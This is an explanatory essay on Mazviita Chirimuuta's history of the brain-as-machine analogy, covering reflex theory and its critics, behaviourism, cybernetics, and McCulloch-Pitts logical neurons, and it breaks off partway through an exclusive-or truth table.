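# Mazviita Chirimuuta's history of the brain-as-machine analogy, from reflex theory to cybernetics

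## What does Chirimuuta's history set out to explain?

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience at the University of Edinburgh, has written a history of how computationalism replaced reflex theory and became the leading framework of theoretical neuroscience in the middle of the twentieth century. Reflex theory held that simple reflexes like the knee jerk are the units of all behaviour and nervous activity. Computationalism holds that the brain produces thought and behaviour by computing, that is, by taking in signals from the senses, transforming them step by step according to rules, and using the results to guide action. The underlying philosophical question is whether neuroscientists are reporting a discovery or using a comparison when they say that the brain computes.

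*The Brain Abstracted* (Chirimuuta, 2024) argues that describing the brain as a machine is a comparison, and that much of its popularity comes from making an extremely complex organ manageable. More broadly, Chirimuuta argues that the dominant ideas in neuroscience make most sense as attempts to simplify the brain. Her warning that these simplifications may leave out what people want to understand is mainly for those who interpret the science, above all philosophers who turn to it to learn what perception or agency is. In an online précis of the book, she describes a worst case for them. If physics had only ever produced models of free fall without air resistance, those models would be no help to someone who wondered why things float and glide. She does not think neuroscience is quite that badly off, but she thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to the danger. Haueis (2026),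 in *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, notes that the book won the 2024 Nayef Al-Rodhan Prize and the 2025 Lakatos Award.

### A puzzle from vision science

Chirimuuta began as a scientist. In an interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 186 Mazviita Chirimuuta* (2024), she recalls taking a first degree in philosophy and psychology and then a doctorate at Cambridge in the early 2000s with the vision scientist David Tolhurst. Her doctoral work combined physiological recordings from the primary visual cortex, an early stage in the brain's processing of signals from the eyes, with psychophysics, which measures what people can and cannot see.

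In the experiments, pairs of nearly identical images flashed on a screen, and observers reported which had slightly higher contrast. The theory being tested treated visual neurons as band-pass filters, which let through one range of frequencies and block the rest. For images the relevant frequency is spatial, and fine stripes have a higher spatial frequency than broad ones. When a photograph is passed through such a filter, only structure of a certain width and orientation remains. Since the 1960s vision scientists had proposed that the early visual system contains an array of these filters, each tuned to its own range, much as Hermann von Helmholtz had proposed in the nineteenth century that the ear splits a complex sound into its component frequencies.

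Chirimuuta tested whether a model built from such filters could predict what observers reported when they looked at ordinary black-and-white photographs. The model neurons were essentially linear, meaning that each did little more than add up the light in different parts of the image, with a fixed weight for each part. She describes the results as mixed, and she was puzzled that such drastically simplified models had any hope of summarizing the responses of the whole visual system. She accepted the computational approach to vision at the time, and she told Brain Inspired that the book is to some extent "an argument with my former self".

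### Why the brain needs simplifying

The textbook account of the nervous system is quite simple. A neuron is an electrically excitable cell with branching fibres called dendrites, which receive signals, and a longer fibre called the axon, which sends them on as brief electrical pulses called action potentials, or spikes. A tiny gap, the synapse, separates the axon from a dendrite of the next neuron. The first neuron releases packets of a chemical, a neurotransmitter, across this gap, and the chemical makes the second neuron more or less likely to spike.

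Almost every part of this picture is more complicated. Chirimuuta opens the book with the figures. The human brain has about 85 billion neurons and roughly as many glia, its other main cells, which scientists long regarded as little more than glue. A neuron in the cortex, the brain's wrinkled outer layer, connects through synapses to an estimated 10,000 other cells. Molecular studies find 2,000 to 3,000 kinds of protein in each synapse, where one might have expected a handful to be enough. Dendrites produce spikes too, and some researchers now model the dendrites of a single cortical neuron as a small neural network.

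The number of neurons in the brain would be less of an obstacle if they were as uniform as the atoms in a grain of salt. Those atoms are too many to count, but they are of two kinds and sit in a regular lattice, so a description of a small piece also fits the rest. Neurons come in many kinds (the retina alone has perhaps 100 to 150), and what each does at a given moment depends heavily on what the others are doing. They also change with experience. Because the brain is never in exactly the same state twice, experimenters present the same stimulus many times, average the responses, and classify the variation between trials as noise. Even in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, it is still not obvious how their joint activity produces each of the worm's movements.

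Anyone who studies the brain therefore has to leave a great deal out. Chirimuuta is scathing about the Human Brain Project, a billion-euro attempt to simulate a mammalian cortex in detail on a supercomputer, for not trying hard enough to separate the relevant details from the irrelevant ones. So she accepts simplification, by which she means any way of making a complex object manageable, in theory or in the laboratory. Her concern is what people conclude once it has worked.

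### Mathematics, reduction and analogy

Chirimuuta distinguishes three strategies. *Mathematical modelling* replaces the thing under study with a quantitative description, and it usually involves both abstraction and idealization. Abstraction leaves out details of the real system, as when a model of a falling body omits air resistance. Idealization describes a system in a way known to be false because the false description is easier to work with, as when a geneticist assumes an infinitely large breeding population. The filter model of a visual neuron does both, since it omits the cell's chemistry and treats the response as a plain sum when it is only roughly one. Chirimuuta holds that even the most elaborate mathematical model simplifies. Her example, borrowed from the philosopher Henri Bergson, is that counting fifty sheep in a flock already means ignoring the differences by which the shepherd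 tells them apart.

In *reduction*, researchers simplify the organism physically. They separate a part from the rest, examine it under conditions that would be impossible in the intact animal, and hope to explain the whole by combining many such results. Much of what neuroscientists know about single neurons comes from thin slices of brain tissue and from cells in a dish. Researchers who use this method assume that a part behaves in roughly the same way in isolation as it does in place. This assumption is risky for brains because neurons adapt to whatever input they receive. Chirimuuta cites the neuroscientists Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli, who worry that experimenters who present only simple stimuli may create the simple responses they then record. Reflex theory is her main example of a failed reductive programme.

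Neuroscientists who use *analogy* treat the brain as though it worked like something outside biology, usually an artifact, and most obviously a computer. If they assume that a brain region computes something, they can ask what it computes and by what procedure, and put off most questions about its cells. The vision scientist David Marr made this approach famous in 1982, when he separated the description of a visual task and the steps that accomplish it from the description of the tissue or hardware that carries out those steps.

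These strategies support one another, and machines suit all of them. Manufacturers make machine parts uniform so that one can replace another, so a mathematical description that ignores the individuality of a gear or a microchip loses nothing important. The parts are also separable, because they were made individually and then assembled, and a reductive explanation reverses that process. Most importantly, people know what a machine is for because people designed it. No one has a design document for the brain, so the scientist borrows one from a machine. This gives a provisional answer to what each part of the brain is supposed to do, and a reason to disregard whatever does not seem to contribute. Even a computer, which is very complicated, can serve as the model because, on Chirimuuta's account, it is far less complicated than the brain of even a small invertebrate.

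The same method has worked very well in physics. Mechanics started as a theory of devices such as pulleys and catapults, and physicists then extended it to falling bodies and the motions of the planets. Chirimuuta points out that this extension assumed that nature works the same way in different kinds of situation. The assumption held in that case, and someone who thinks the brain computes could fairly cite it as a precedent. It is much less clear whether the assumption also holds between manufactured things and living ones.

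### Older comparisons between bodies and machines

That last question is much older than neuroscience. In the *Principles* of 1644, René Descartes wrote that he recognized no difference between artifacts and natural bodies, except that the mechanisms in artifacts are mostly large enough to perceive. He proposed to investigate nature the way a person experienced with machinery looks at some parts of a machine and guesses the design of the parts out of sight. The philosopher Margaret Cavendish disagreed in 1664, denying that human art could demonstrate how nature works. In the eighteenth century, makers of automata such as Jacques de Vaucanson built moving figures partly as research. According to the historian Georges Canguilhem, whom Chirimuuta cites, they hoped to explain a bodily function by reproducing its effects in a mechanism they already understood. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz accepted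 that organisms are machines but called them "divine machines", whose parts are themselves machines, and so on without end. Someone who takes apart a clockwork toy, by contrast, soon reaches plain pieces of metal. Chirimuuta thinks that the brain is much closer to Leibniz's description than to the toy, and that comparing it with a computer is useful because it lets scientists ignore the inner layers.

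### The literal and the analogical interpretation

If a computational model of some part of the brain predicts the data well, what the scientist has learned depends largely on why simple models succeed in general. Chirimuuta contrasts two traditional views of why scientists look for simplicity. Galileo held that the book of the universe is written in mathematics, which suggests that a simple mathematical theory is a likely guide to the truth. The physicist Pierre Duhem thought that scientists prefer simple formulas because the human mind is weak. Chirimuuta sides with Duhem. She told Brain Inspired that she used to share the common assumption that a simplified model uncovers a simplicity already present beneath the messy data. She now doubts that anything justifies this assumption, since closer experimental study of the brain keeps revealing further levels of complexity.

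This disagreement carries over to computational models. On the *literal interpretation*, a successful model shows that the brain itself performs the computation. A weather model only represents a storm, but on this view a model of a neural circuit does the same thing as the circuit, which is to process information. Chirimuuta believes that most neuroscientists hold this view, if "computer" is defined broadly enough. Those who object that the brain is not a computer usually mean that it is not a digital machine that works one step at a time, and they go on to describe it as another kind of computer.

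Chirimuuta holds the *analogical interpretation*, according to which the model's success shows that it is useful to compare the brain to something that computes. The brain is like the computer in some respects, and scientists' interests and methods partly determine which respects stand out. She does not mean that the brain and the model share a hidden computational structure, because that would make the analogical interpretation the same as the literal one. She also does not doubt that neurons exist or that experimenters can measure them.

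Her illustration comes from nuclear physics, where the liquid-drop model treats the atomic nucleus as if it were a drop of liquid. A physicist who took the model literally would have to explain what distinguishes a liquid from a solid, in what sense a nucleus is liquid, and why models that don't assume it is liquid also make successful predictions. Someone who says only that the nucleus resembles a drop in certain ways can use the model without answering these questions. Chirimuuta proposes to treat the computational model of the brain the same way. The illustration clarifies her position but doesn't establish it. Someone who takes the computational model literally will reply that the brain really does compute, whereas a nucleus isn't really liquid, and settling that dispute requires separate arguments.

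### What kind of history it is

Chirimuuta wrote the historical chapters as case studies for this philosophical argument, not as a general history of neuroscience. She says that looking at the past through the single theme of simplification is itself a simplifying strategy, and that other themes might have yielded other insights. Her treatment of reflex theory omits much of the variety of opinion among its supporters. Her account of the computing brain follows cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in animals and machines. It leaves out a second route, through symbolic AI and the cognitive science that followed the work of the linguist Noam Chomsky. Symbolic AI tried to produce intelligence by having programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Her account also leaves out the economic and political conditions in which cybernetics developed in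 Britain and the United States.

Reviewers have mostly seen the single theme as a strength. Burnston (2024), in *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*, praises the book for uniting historical theories and current approaches in one philosophical framework. The University of Edinburgh, in *Philosophy lecturer's book wins second accolade*, calls the history "opinionated", apparently as a compliment. But the selection of material limits what the history can support. It can show that the computer comparison made the brain easier to study, and that scientists valued it for that reason. To judge how much this mattered compared with funding, politics or the example of early AI, a historian would need the material that Chirimuuta sets aside.

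## Why was the reflex taken as the unit of brain and behaviour, and why did the theory fail?

When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the tap stretches the thigh muscle. Sense organs in the muscle respond to the stretch, and sensory nerve fibres carry a signal from them to the spinal cord. There the signal excites motor nerve fibres, which run back to the same muscle and make it contract, so the leg kicks. This doesn't require the brain. A route like this, from a sense organ to the central nervous system and back out to a muscle or gland, is called a reflex arc. Physiologists discovered the reflex arc in the 1830s.

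By the early twentieth century many physiologists and psychologists had adopted reflex theory. They saw running and leaping as simple reflexes strung together, and they thought that learning added new ones. Chirimuuta (2021), in *Reflex theory, cautionary tale*, quotes the psychologist Franklin Fearing, who in 1930 compared the influence of the reflex on the study of behaviour to Newton's influence on physics. But people still use Newton's mechanics every day, even though it is strictly false, whereas neuroscientists no longer use reflex theory. They still teach the reflex arc as anatomy, but they have given up the idea that everything else the nervous system does reduces to it.

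### How the reflex displaced the will

Part of the theory's appeal was a long run of successes. The psychologist B. F. Skinner, a supporter, told this history in *The Concept of the Reflex in the Description of Behavior* (1931). He argued that Descartes got the idea of a stimulus from the mechanical figures in the French royal fountains. Visitors who approached a bathing Diana stepped on hidden plates that made her retreat into the rose bushes. Descartes proposed that the sense organs work like the plates, releasing energy already stored in the body. In Skinner's view, the proposal had no influence on later physiologists, who had to rediscover the stimulus through a century of experiments on muscles and nerves.

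The physiologist Marshall Hall beheaded a newt and showed that its body still moved when he applied the right stimulus. He concluded that the spinal cord handles reflexes and that the will acts through the brain. But he classed a movement as voluntary mainly because he could find no stimulus for it. By that test, whenever someone discovered a new stimulus, some behaviour once considered voluntary had to be reclassified as a reflex. For example, physiologists called part of a dog's digestive secretion "psychic" because they could not control it, until Ivan Pavlov found the signals that triggered it.

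Someone who had watched this happen for decades could reasonably expect the rest of behaviour to be explained the same way, but this was still an extrapolation. Finding a stimulus for a response shows only that the response has an outside cause, not that it is a fixed component of larger actions.

### Loeb, Pavlov and Sherrington

Jacques Loeb, who worked mostly on invertebrates, wanted biologists to break an animal down into simple components, as physicists do with a complicated motion. In 1900 he identified these components as reflexes, such as the closing of the eyelid when something approaches and the narrowing of the pupil in light. Invertebrates suited this method because they have no cerebral cortex to inhibit their reflexes, so an experimenter could hope to see the reflexes in pure form. Chirimuuta compares reflexes, as Loeb understood them, to atoms in the original sense of the word,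 which are indivisible and have the same properties in every combination.

Pavlov applied the idea to learning in dogs. An *unconditioned* reflex, such as salivating at food, is present from birth and survives removal of the cortex. A *conditioned* reflex develops when an arbitrary stimulus repeatedly accompanies one that already triggers a reflex. If a metronome ticks whenever food arrives, the dog eventually salivates at the ticking alone. Conditioned reflexes disappear when a surgeon removes the cortex, so Pavlov located them there. He did not posit a higher mental faculty controlling either kind of reflex.

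Conditioned reflexes were also easy to disrupt. Pavlov complained of footsteps, slamming doors, passing vans and even shadows through the window. He had a laboratory built in Petrograd that isolated each dog from other dogs and from the experimenter.

The British physiologist Charles Sherrington studied how reflexes combine into coordinated movement, which he called integration. He removed the cortex of cats and dogs, or used "spinal" animals from which he had removed the whole brain. *From the Reflex Machine to the Changeable Brain* (Chirimuuta, 2024) includes a photograph of his cat decerebrator, which is now in an Edinburgh museum. The brain normally inhibits many spinal reflexes, so he expected them to appear more clearly without it. He hoped the reflexes of these animals would turn out to be the building blocks of what an intact dog does when it catches a ball.

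Sherrington was more cautious than Loeb or Pavlov and never accepted that reflexes were the basis of all mental life. The International Brain Research Organization's *The History of Reflexes Part 2* (2018) describes how his 1906 book, *The Integrative Action of the Nervous System*, starts with the simple reflex in the spinal animal before turning to the complex patterns that the brain controls. He called even the simple reflex a "convenient, if not a probable, fiction", because all parts of the nervous system are connected and he thought that probably none of them ever reacts alone. He also called it an abstraction, but "idealization" is more accurate, since he thought the description was probably false. The University of Oxford's online account of the book describes its view of nervous action as holistic and physicalist but not mechanical, a description that would not fit Loeb.

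### Reflexes that would not stay the same

If reflexes are the elements of behaviour, at least the simplest ones should be stable, but experimenters found that they were not. Much of the evidence came from supporters of the theory. A dog scratches when something irritates a certain area of its skin, and Sherrington reported that the sensitivity of this area changed from day to day. The knee jerk varies with a person's posture and attention. Pavlov described two dogs that, after many conditioning experiments, fell into a kind of hypnotic stupor and stopped responding as expected to both conditioned and unconditioned stimuli.

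A supporter of reflex theory could reply that variation only shows that the experimenter has missed a stimulus. Skinner gave the example of the physiologist Eduard Pflüger, who noticed in 1853 that a brainless frog moved its leg differently on different occasions, although he kept the stimulus constant. Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord must have a mind of its own. Later researchers showed that the frog's posture was producing further stimuli, which altered the response. Once they took posture into account, they could predict the movement without assuming a spinal mind.

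This is a good answer to Pflüger, but it does not show that the reflex is an element of behaviour. Kurt Goldstein, a German neurologist and the theory's most persistent critic, agreed that variable responses are lawful once all their causes are known, but he argued that those causes include the state of the rest of the body. If a frog's response to a touch on the foot depends on how its whole body is positioned, the response is predictable, but the reflex is not a part with fixed properties.

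Supporters also explained failures by inhibition. When a stimulus did not produce its usual reflex, they inferred that some other process had blocked it. The philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty objected in 1942 that theorists used terms like "inhibition" and "disinhibition" *ad hoc*, only to cover the gap between theory and observation. An appeal to inhibition is legitimate if there is independent evidence that it occurred, but without such evidence no observation could count against the theory. Pavlov similarly attributed a confined dog's restlessness to a "freedom reflex" and its curiosity to a "What-is-it?" reflex, which Fearing said made complex behaviour simple, at least verbally.

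### Objections to the method

Other critics attacked the way reflex theorists divided up behaviour. The philosopher John Dewey, in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), discussed a child who reaches for a candle and gets burned. On the usual account, the light is a stimulus and reaching is the response, then the burn is a new stimulus and pulling back is the response. Dewey replied that the sequence begins with the act of looking, which already involves moving the eyes and head. Sight then guides the hand, and the child must keep looking at the candle to reach it. After the burn, the child sees a light that means pain. Dewey called the process a circuit instead of an arc because movement and sensation determine each other.

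Dewey accepted that responses follow stimuli, but he thought "stimulus" and "response" were names for roles that an event can play within an action, and that one event can play both. A sudden noise, for example, is a different experience for someone reading a book than for someone keeping watch alone at night. This argument damages the psychology of reflexes more than the physiology, since the doctor's tap on the knee comes from outside the patient's activity. But attention affects the knee jerk, which suggests that the patient's activity matters even there.

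The physiologist Theodore Hough objected to extending reflex theory from the spinal cord to the brain. In 1915 he told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that physiologists could trace the pathways into and out of the cortex, but did not know what happened in between. He said it might be just an ordinary reflex of enormously greater complexity, but doubted that anyone could be reasonably sure. Chirimuuta thinks that reflex theorists made the simplest assumption they could, given how little they knew about the brain, and that later research proved it wrong.

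Goldstein's main objection was that experimenters studied damaged animals in artificial conditions, then treated whatever they saw there as the normal reflex and everything else as a modification of it. In *The Organism* (1934) he called reflexes an "expression of experimentally produced injury", and he pointed out that an animal walking over familiar ground moves quite differently. Pavlov's dogs were uninjured, but Goldstein argued that animals living away from humans do not encounter the exact, repeated pairing of two stimuli, and that Pavlov had therefore learned something about how people train animals but little about how animals learn. The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings had already made a similar objection to Loeb, who explained how animals move by their responses to electric currents, which the animals he studied do not meet in their normal surroundings.

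Sherrington could answer some of these objections by saying that the simple reflex was a fiction, as he admitted, and that scientists often use fictions. Merleau-Ponty replied that the reflex is real, but is a special case that occurs under laboratory conditions and cannot explain the rest of behaviour. He also thought that Sherrington's own discoveries about coordination did not fit the theory he was trying to preserve. This seems the right line of criticism. A physicist can start with free fall and add air resistance to get closer to the path of a real object, but the critics doubted that anyone could explain how a dog walks by starting with isolated reflexes and adding to them in the same way.

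### Skinner's instrumentalist reply

Skinner thought that most of these objections missed the point. He defined a reflex as an observed correlation between a stimulus and a response. In his 1940 review of *The Organism*, he complained that Goldstein had spent his effort on the "probably meaningless and certainly unimportant question" of whether reflexes exist apart from such observations. Skinner and his teacher William Crozier had earlier argued that the electron and the gene, like the reflex, were names for sets of observations, and that nobody thought physics or genetics was in trouble because of it.

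This position is a form of *instrumentalism*, the view that scientists should judge a theory as a tool, by how well it works. It suited the American behaviourists, who studied observable behaviour and avoided talk of inner mental states. John Watson, their founder, had declared in 1913 that the goal of psychology was to predict and control behaviour, and he took much of this outlook from Loeb. If control is the goal, it doesn't matter that the experiments are artificial, because the experimenter is producing simple behaviour and doesn't claim to find it in nature.

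Chirimuuta accepts that this answers many of the criticisms, but in *The Brain Abstracted* she doubts that Skinner was consistently an instrumentalist. He later described his work as a search for an order that he assumed existed in behaviour. He also started from the idea that an animal is a machine-like system that someone could in principle control completely by controlling its stimuli.

Goldstein started from the opposite idea. Chirimuuta thinks the deepest difference between them was over agency, meaning an organism's spontaneous, self-determined activity, which need not be conscious. Behaviourists did study things that animals did on their own initiative, but their purpose was to bring that activity under outside control. In *operant conditioning*, Skinner's main method, the experimenter waits for an animal to do something and then rewards the animal so that it does the same thing more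 often.

Goldstein treated patients with brain damage and believed that they recovered by realizing their own capacities, with a doctor's help. He distinguished *training*, which develops an individual's natural capacities, from *drill*, which imposes a performance unrelated to them, and he classed conditioning as drill. He also thought that causation is circular both within the nervous system, where each process affects the others, and between an animal and its surroundings.

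Skinner complained that Goldstein's view was unclear and metaphysical, and Chirimuuta concedes that a scientist who simplifies less will describe things less clearly. She adds that reflex theorists got their clarity by assuming that Goldstein was wrong about how widely the parts of an organism influence one another.

### The Brelands' misbehaving animals

If control was the goal, the behaviourists can be judged by how much of it they achieved. Keller and Marian Breland, former assistants on Skinner's pigeon project, set up a business that used operant conditioning to train animals for shows, advertisements and shop displays. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they described what went wrong.

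The Brelands rewarded a raccoon with food for picking up coins and dropping them into a metal box. It easily learned to pick up a single coin, but it had trouble letting go. When the task required two coins, the raccoon spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without releasing them. The rubbing got worse even though it earned no food, and the Brelands had to abandon the display.

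Pigs that carried large wooden coins to a piggy bank did well at first. After some weeks or months they began dropping the coins, pushing them along the ground with their snouts and tossing them in the air. Eventually a pig would take about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. Making the pigs hungrier did not help, even when they were too slow to earn enough to eat.

In another exhibit, chickens had to peck plastic capsules off a slide towards the customer, but about a fifth of them dragged the capsules into the cage and hammered them on the floor.

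In each case the animal had slipped into the way its species handles food. Raccoons rub and wash their prey, pigs root, and chickens break open seed pods and kill grubs. The Brelands called this "instinctive drift". They blamed three unstated assumptions of the behaviourists: that an animal arrives in the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species are unimportant, and that any response can be attached to any stimulus about equally well. After fourteen years they concluded that nobody could adequately understand, predict or control a species' behaviour without knowing its instincts, its evolutionary history and its place in nature.

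Chirimuuta takes this to show that reflex theory failed by its own standard, because the artificial conditions that were supposed to be harmless mattered once anyone tried to use the results elsewhere. She adds that Skinner's hopes of building a better society through conditioning were not fulfilled. Apart from marketing and advertising, she says, the programme achieved nothing comparable to the contraceptive pill, which came from another line of research associated with Loeb.

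The Brelands' paper supports this verdict less strongly than it first appears to. They called their examples "a clear and utter failure of conditioning theory", but they also reported that they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species and had achieved their aim of making animal psychology work as engineering. They said they did not mean to disparage conditioning techniques. In CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, Marian Breland recalls that behaviour analysts, at first including Skinner, thought the couple were abandoning the field, and that the couple later made up with him.

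Operant conditioning is also quite different from the theory that all behaviour consists of simple reflexes, so its failures are only indirect evidence against that theory. Chirimuuta also leaves out behaviour therapy, in which clinicians treat phobias with methods derived from conditioning experiments. The record supports the claim that behaviourists achieved far less control than they promised, but not the claim that their methods were useless outside the laboratory.

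### Why the theory lasted

Reflex theory survived its critics for decades partly because it was easy to teach. Hough remarked on its "diagrammatic clearness", and Fearing warned that the neat textbook drawing of a reflex arc was misleading even for fairly simple animals. In 1931 the psychologist Karl Lashley, who had once studied with Watson, wrote that textbook authors had copied a simple account from one another until it seemed beyond question. Students learned it early and came to trust it, he said, and hardly anyone went back to the original research, where the difficulties and unsupported assumptions were still visible. Lashley opposed the theory and was not a neutral witness, but he gives a plausible account of how a convenient fiction could become accepted as fact without new evidence.

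Chirimuuta says that reflex theory lost its place when the comparison with computers gave neuroscientists another way to simplify the brain. She leaves open how much influence the theory's critics had.

### Was simplification the mistake?

At a workshop where Chirimuuta presented this history, the philosopher Oron Shagrir raised what he called the obvious objection. He argued that scientists have to simplify, and that although reflex theory took them in the wrong direction, this shows only that the theory was wrong and is not evidence against simplification in general.

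Chirimuuta agreed that every science simplifies, but she was more interested in which simplifications scientists choose and how radical they are. Physicists developed their methods on relatively simple objects, so a biologist who borrows those methods is likely to underestimate how many factors matter and how much they interact. A doctor who makes this mistake with a neurological patient will start with the wrong approach.

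This is a reasonable answer, but it means that the failure of reflex theory can't serve as a general argument that later simplifications fail too. Each one has to be examined separately. Chirimuuta suggests two warning signs of a bad simplification: theorists protect the theory with ad hoc additions and verbal tricks, and results that hold in the laboratory fail outside it. Nedah Nemati, in a symposium on the book that Haueis summarizes, thinks that whether a simplification is bad depends on the particular research project. On her account, even a Skinner box, the cage used for operant conditioning, can be a productive simplification, because its physical design lets researchers work efficiently.

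Early in the twentieth century, the physiologist Thomas Graham Brown found that a cat's spinal cord could produce the alternating rhythm of stepping even after he had cut the sensory nerves from the legs. A chain of reflexes cannot easily explain this, because each step should need a stimulus from the one before. Graham Brown proposed that the cord contains pairs of "half centres", one driving the muscles that bend the leg and the other driving those that straighten it. Each inhibits the other, and they alternate. Modern models of walking still use versions of this idea.

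Graham Brown simplified at least as drastically as Sherrington. He cut away even more of the animal and still explained a complex movement by a small, standard component. For walking, then, reflex theory's mistake seems to have been its choice of unit. Chirimuuta mentions Graham Brown but leaves him out of her list of critics because he did not object to breaking the nervous system down into elements. That is fair in a history of objections to simplification, but the critics who remain mostly thought the whole method was mistaken, so the failure looks more like a failure of method than it may have been. Still, a half centre explains one kind of rhythm, and its success is no reason to conclude that all behaviour consists of half centres, as reflex theorists had concluded about reflexes.

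In his review of the book, Burnston makes the related criticism that Chirimuuta treats reductionism as if it always meant atomism, the search for parts that never change. Many neuroscientists now break the brain down into parts while accepting that a part may do different things in different contexts. Chirimuuta had already written in 2021 that an opponent of reductionism could reply that a short list of functions for each part still greatly underestimates how unstable the brain is, and that the list looks short only because experimenters have tested so few conditions. Experiments could test part of this disagreement. If researchers let animals behave more freely and the lists stay short, Burnston's kind of decomposition will look sound, but if every new setting adds another function, Goldstein's objection will apply to it too.

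## How did cybernetics replace the reflex machine with the computing brain?

In 1929 the American psychologist Clark Hull and H. D. Baernstein described a device that imitated a conditioned reflex. Hull had read a new translation of Pavlov shortly before moving to Yale that year (National Academy of Sciences memoir, 2024). He and Baernstein reported a growing belief that the conditioned reflex was the basic mechanism of "the entire mental life". If so, a machine with conditioned reflexes ought to learn and perhaps show some intelligence. In *The Brain Abstracted*, Chirimuuta describes the device as a test of this theory.

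The test was lenient, because a machine that learns to respond to a new signal shows only that this kind of learning does not require living tissue. It does not show that a dog learns the same way, or that thought consists of conditioned reflexes. But Hull and Baernstein had changed the method by building a machine to stand in for the animals that Pavlov and Sherrington experimented on.

### Two routes to a mathematical brain science

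Reflex theorists used little mathematics. Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist who emigrated from Ukraine and set up a biophysics laboratory at the University of Chicago, wanted to change that. He modelled the excitation of nerves and the conditioned reflex as a physicist models matter, starting with a drastically simplified description and planning to add complications in second and third approximations. In 1934 he argued that the complexity of living things was a reason to use mathematics, because people can sometimes understand a simple phenomenon just by looking at it, but never a complex one. Colleagues who knew more biology complained that his models were unrealistic, had little to do with experiments and predicted poorly.

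The founders of cybernetics mostly worked less directly, by building a device that behaved somewhat like a part of the nervous system, describing it mathematically, and using that description as a first approximation to the brain. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener explained the reasoning in 1945. They called such a device a *material model*, a simpler system that stands in for a complex one and shares the properties the scientist wants to study. It lets the scientist replace something unfamiliar with something familiar, and it is often easier to experiment on.

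The primatologist Solly Zuckerman recommended this route in 1950, in a book on the physical basis of mind. In the same book, Sherrington and his fellow physiologist E. D. Adrian were pessimistic about explaining the mind in material terms. Zuckerman agreed that a "direct attack on the living organism" was unlikely to succeed, but he thought machines could represent at least part of the problem by analogy. He suggested digital computers as models of memory.

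Chirimuuta's contrast between the two routes is useful but a little too neat, because Rashevsky himself published papers in 1931 on learning in physical systems and on physical models of brain mechanisms.

### Feedback and purpose

Wiener came to cybernetics through anti-aircraft guns. Malapi-Nelson (2015) explains in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* that a shell could take twenty seconds to reach the right height, by which time a fighter plane had moved on. Wiener proposed a machine that would predict the plane's position statistically from its earlier path.

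Wiener's later work on control centred on *negative feedback*, in which a system measures how far it is from a target state and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does. He named the field cybernetics, after the Greek word for a steersman. Powers (2020), in *The Cybernetic Origins of Life*, notes that Wiener introduced feedback with two patients who could not walk properly, one because of spinal cord damage and the other because of damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that adjusts movement. Wiener treated both conditions as failures of feedback.

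This was a departure from the reflex arc, in which a signal goes in and a response comes out, because in a feedback loop the response also changes the next signal. Dewey had asked for something like this in 1896, when he said that the child reaching for the candle was part of a circuit. Chirimuuta points out that machines designed for a goal also gave researchers trained in physics a respectable way to talk about purpose.

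### Ashby's and Walter's machines

In Britain, Ross Ashby and Grey Walter both studied the brain professionally and built machines as a hobby. Ashby argued in *Design for a Brain* (1952) that existing machines differed from the brain only because their inventors had not yet used the principle that makes the brain adaptive. He wrote that with this principle, a machine's behaviour could be "as adaptive as we please", and that the principle might also explain human adaptiveness.

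Ashby's best-known machine, the homeostat, consisted of four linked electrical units. If a disturbance pushed a unit's reading outside set limits, the unit kept switching to new settings at random until the whole machine was stable again. This supports the claim that a machine can adapt, at least in a modest sense. The claim that people adapt the same way needs separate evidence, since an animal might recover its balance by some other method.

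Walter's "tortoises" were small wheeled robots that steered towards lights and avoided obstacles. Their model nervous system had just two "sense reflexes", yet they appeared to explore a room purposefully. A later version had an imitation conditioned reflex and could learn. Walter had studied at Cambridge under a scientist trained by Pavlov, and had met Pavlov.

Walter admitted that nobody could rebuild a nervous system neuron by neuron, but he thought a simple machine could share some of the brain's core functions. He believed that his robots not only behaved like animals but also worked on the same principles, such as keeping their internal state stable, and he called them "part of a mirror of the brain".

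But the tortoises are also a reason to doubt this. If two reflexes are enough to make a robot look purposeful, looking purposeful is poor evidence about the mechanism that produces the behavior. An animal that moves like one of these robots may have a quite different mechanism.

### A neuron as a logical device

Warren McCulloch, an American neurologist and psychiatrist, wanted to know how the brain makes logical thought possible. *(Physio)logical Circuits* (Abraham, 2002) recounts that in 1923 he began looking for the simplest possible mental event, which he called a "psychon". It would either happen or not, and it would happen only if its cause had happened. Around 1929 he realized that nerve impulses fit this description, because a neuron either fires or does not. A statement in logic is also either true or false, so he could treat the firing of a neuron as a statement, and the connections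 between neurons as logical relations between statements.

Walter Pitts, a largely self-taught logician from Detroit, met McCulloch at the age of eighteen and supplied much of the mathematics, according to *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026). Both men belonged to Rashevsky's circle in Chicago. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, made five assumptions:

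1. A neuron either fires or does not.
2. To fire, it needs a fixed number of excitatory synapses to be active at almost the same time. This number does not depend on the neuron's past activity or on where the synapses are.
3. The only delay that matters is the one at the synapse.
4. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing, however much excitation it receives.
5. The connections never change.

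The third assumption lets time run in equal steps. If a neuron's *threshold* is the number of excitatory inputs it needs, the rule is that it fires at one step if, at the step before, at least that many excitatory inputs fired and no inhibitory input did. (McCulloch and Pitts required the total to exceed the threshold, which changes the numbers but not what the networks can do.)

Suppose two neurons, A and B, connect to a third. If both connections are excitatory and the third neuron has a threshold of 2, it fires only when A and B have both fired, so it computes AND. With a threshold of 1, it fires when either has fired, so it computes OR. If A excites it and B inhibits it, with a threshold of 1, it computes "A and not B".

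No single neuron of this kind can compute *exclusive-or*, which is true when exactly one of A and B is true. Each input would have to fire the neuron on its own, so both would have to be excitatory, but then the neuron would also fire when both were active. Three neurons can do it. C computes "A and not B", D computes "B and not A", and E computes "C or D". In this table, 1 means a neuron fires and 0 means it does not.

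| A (step 0) | B (step 0) | C: A and not B (step 1) | D: B and not A (step 1) | E: C or D (step 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
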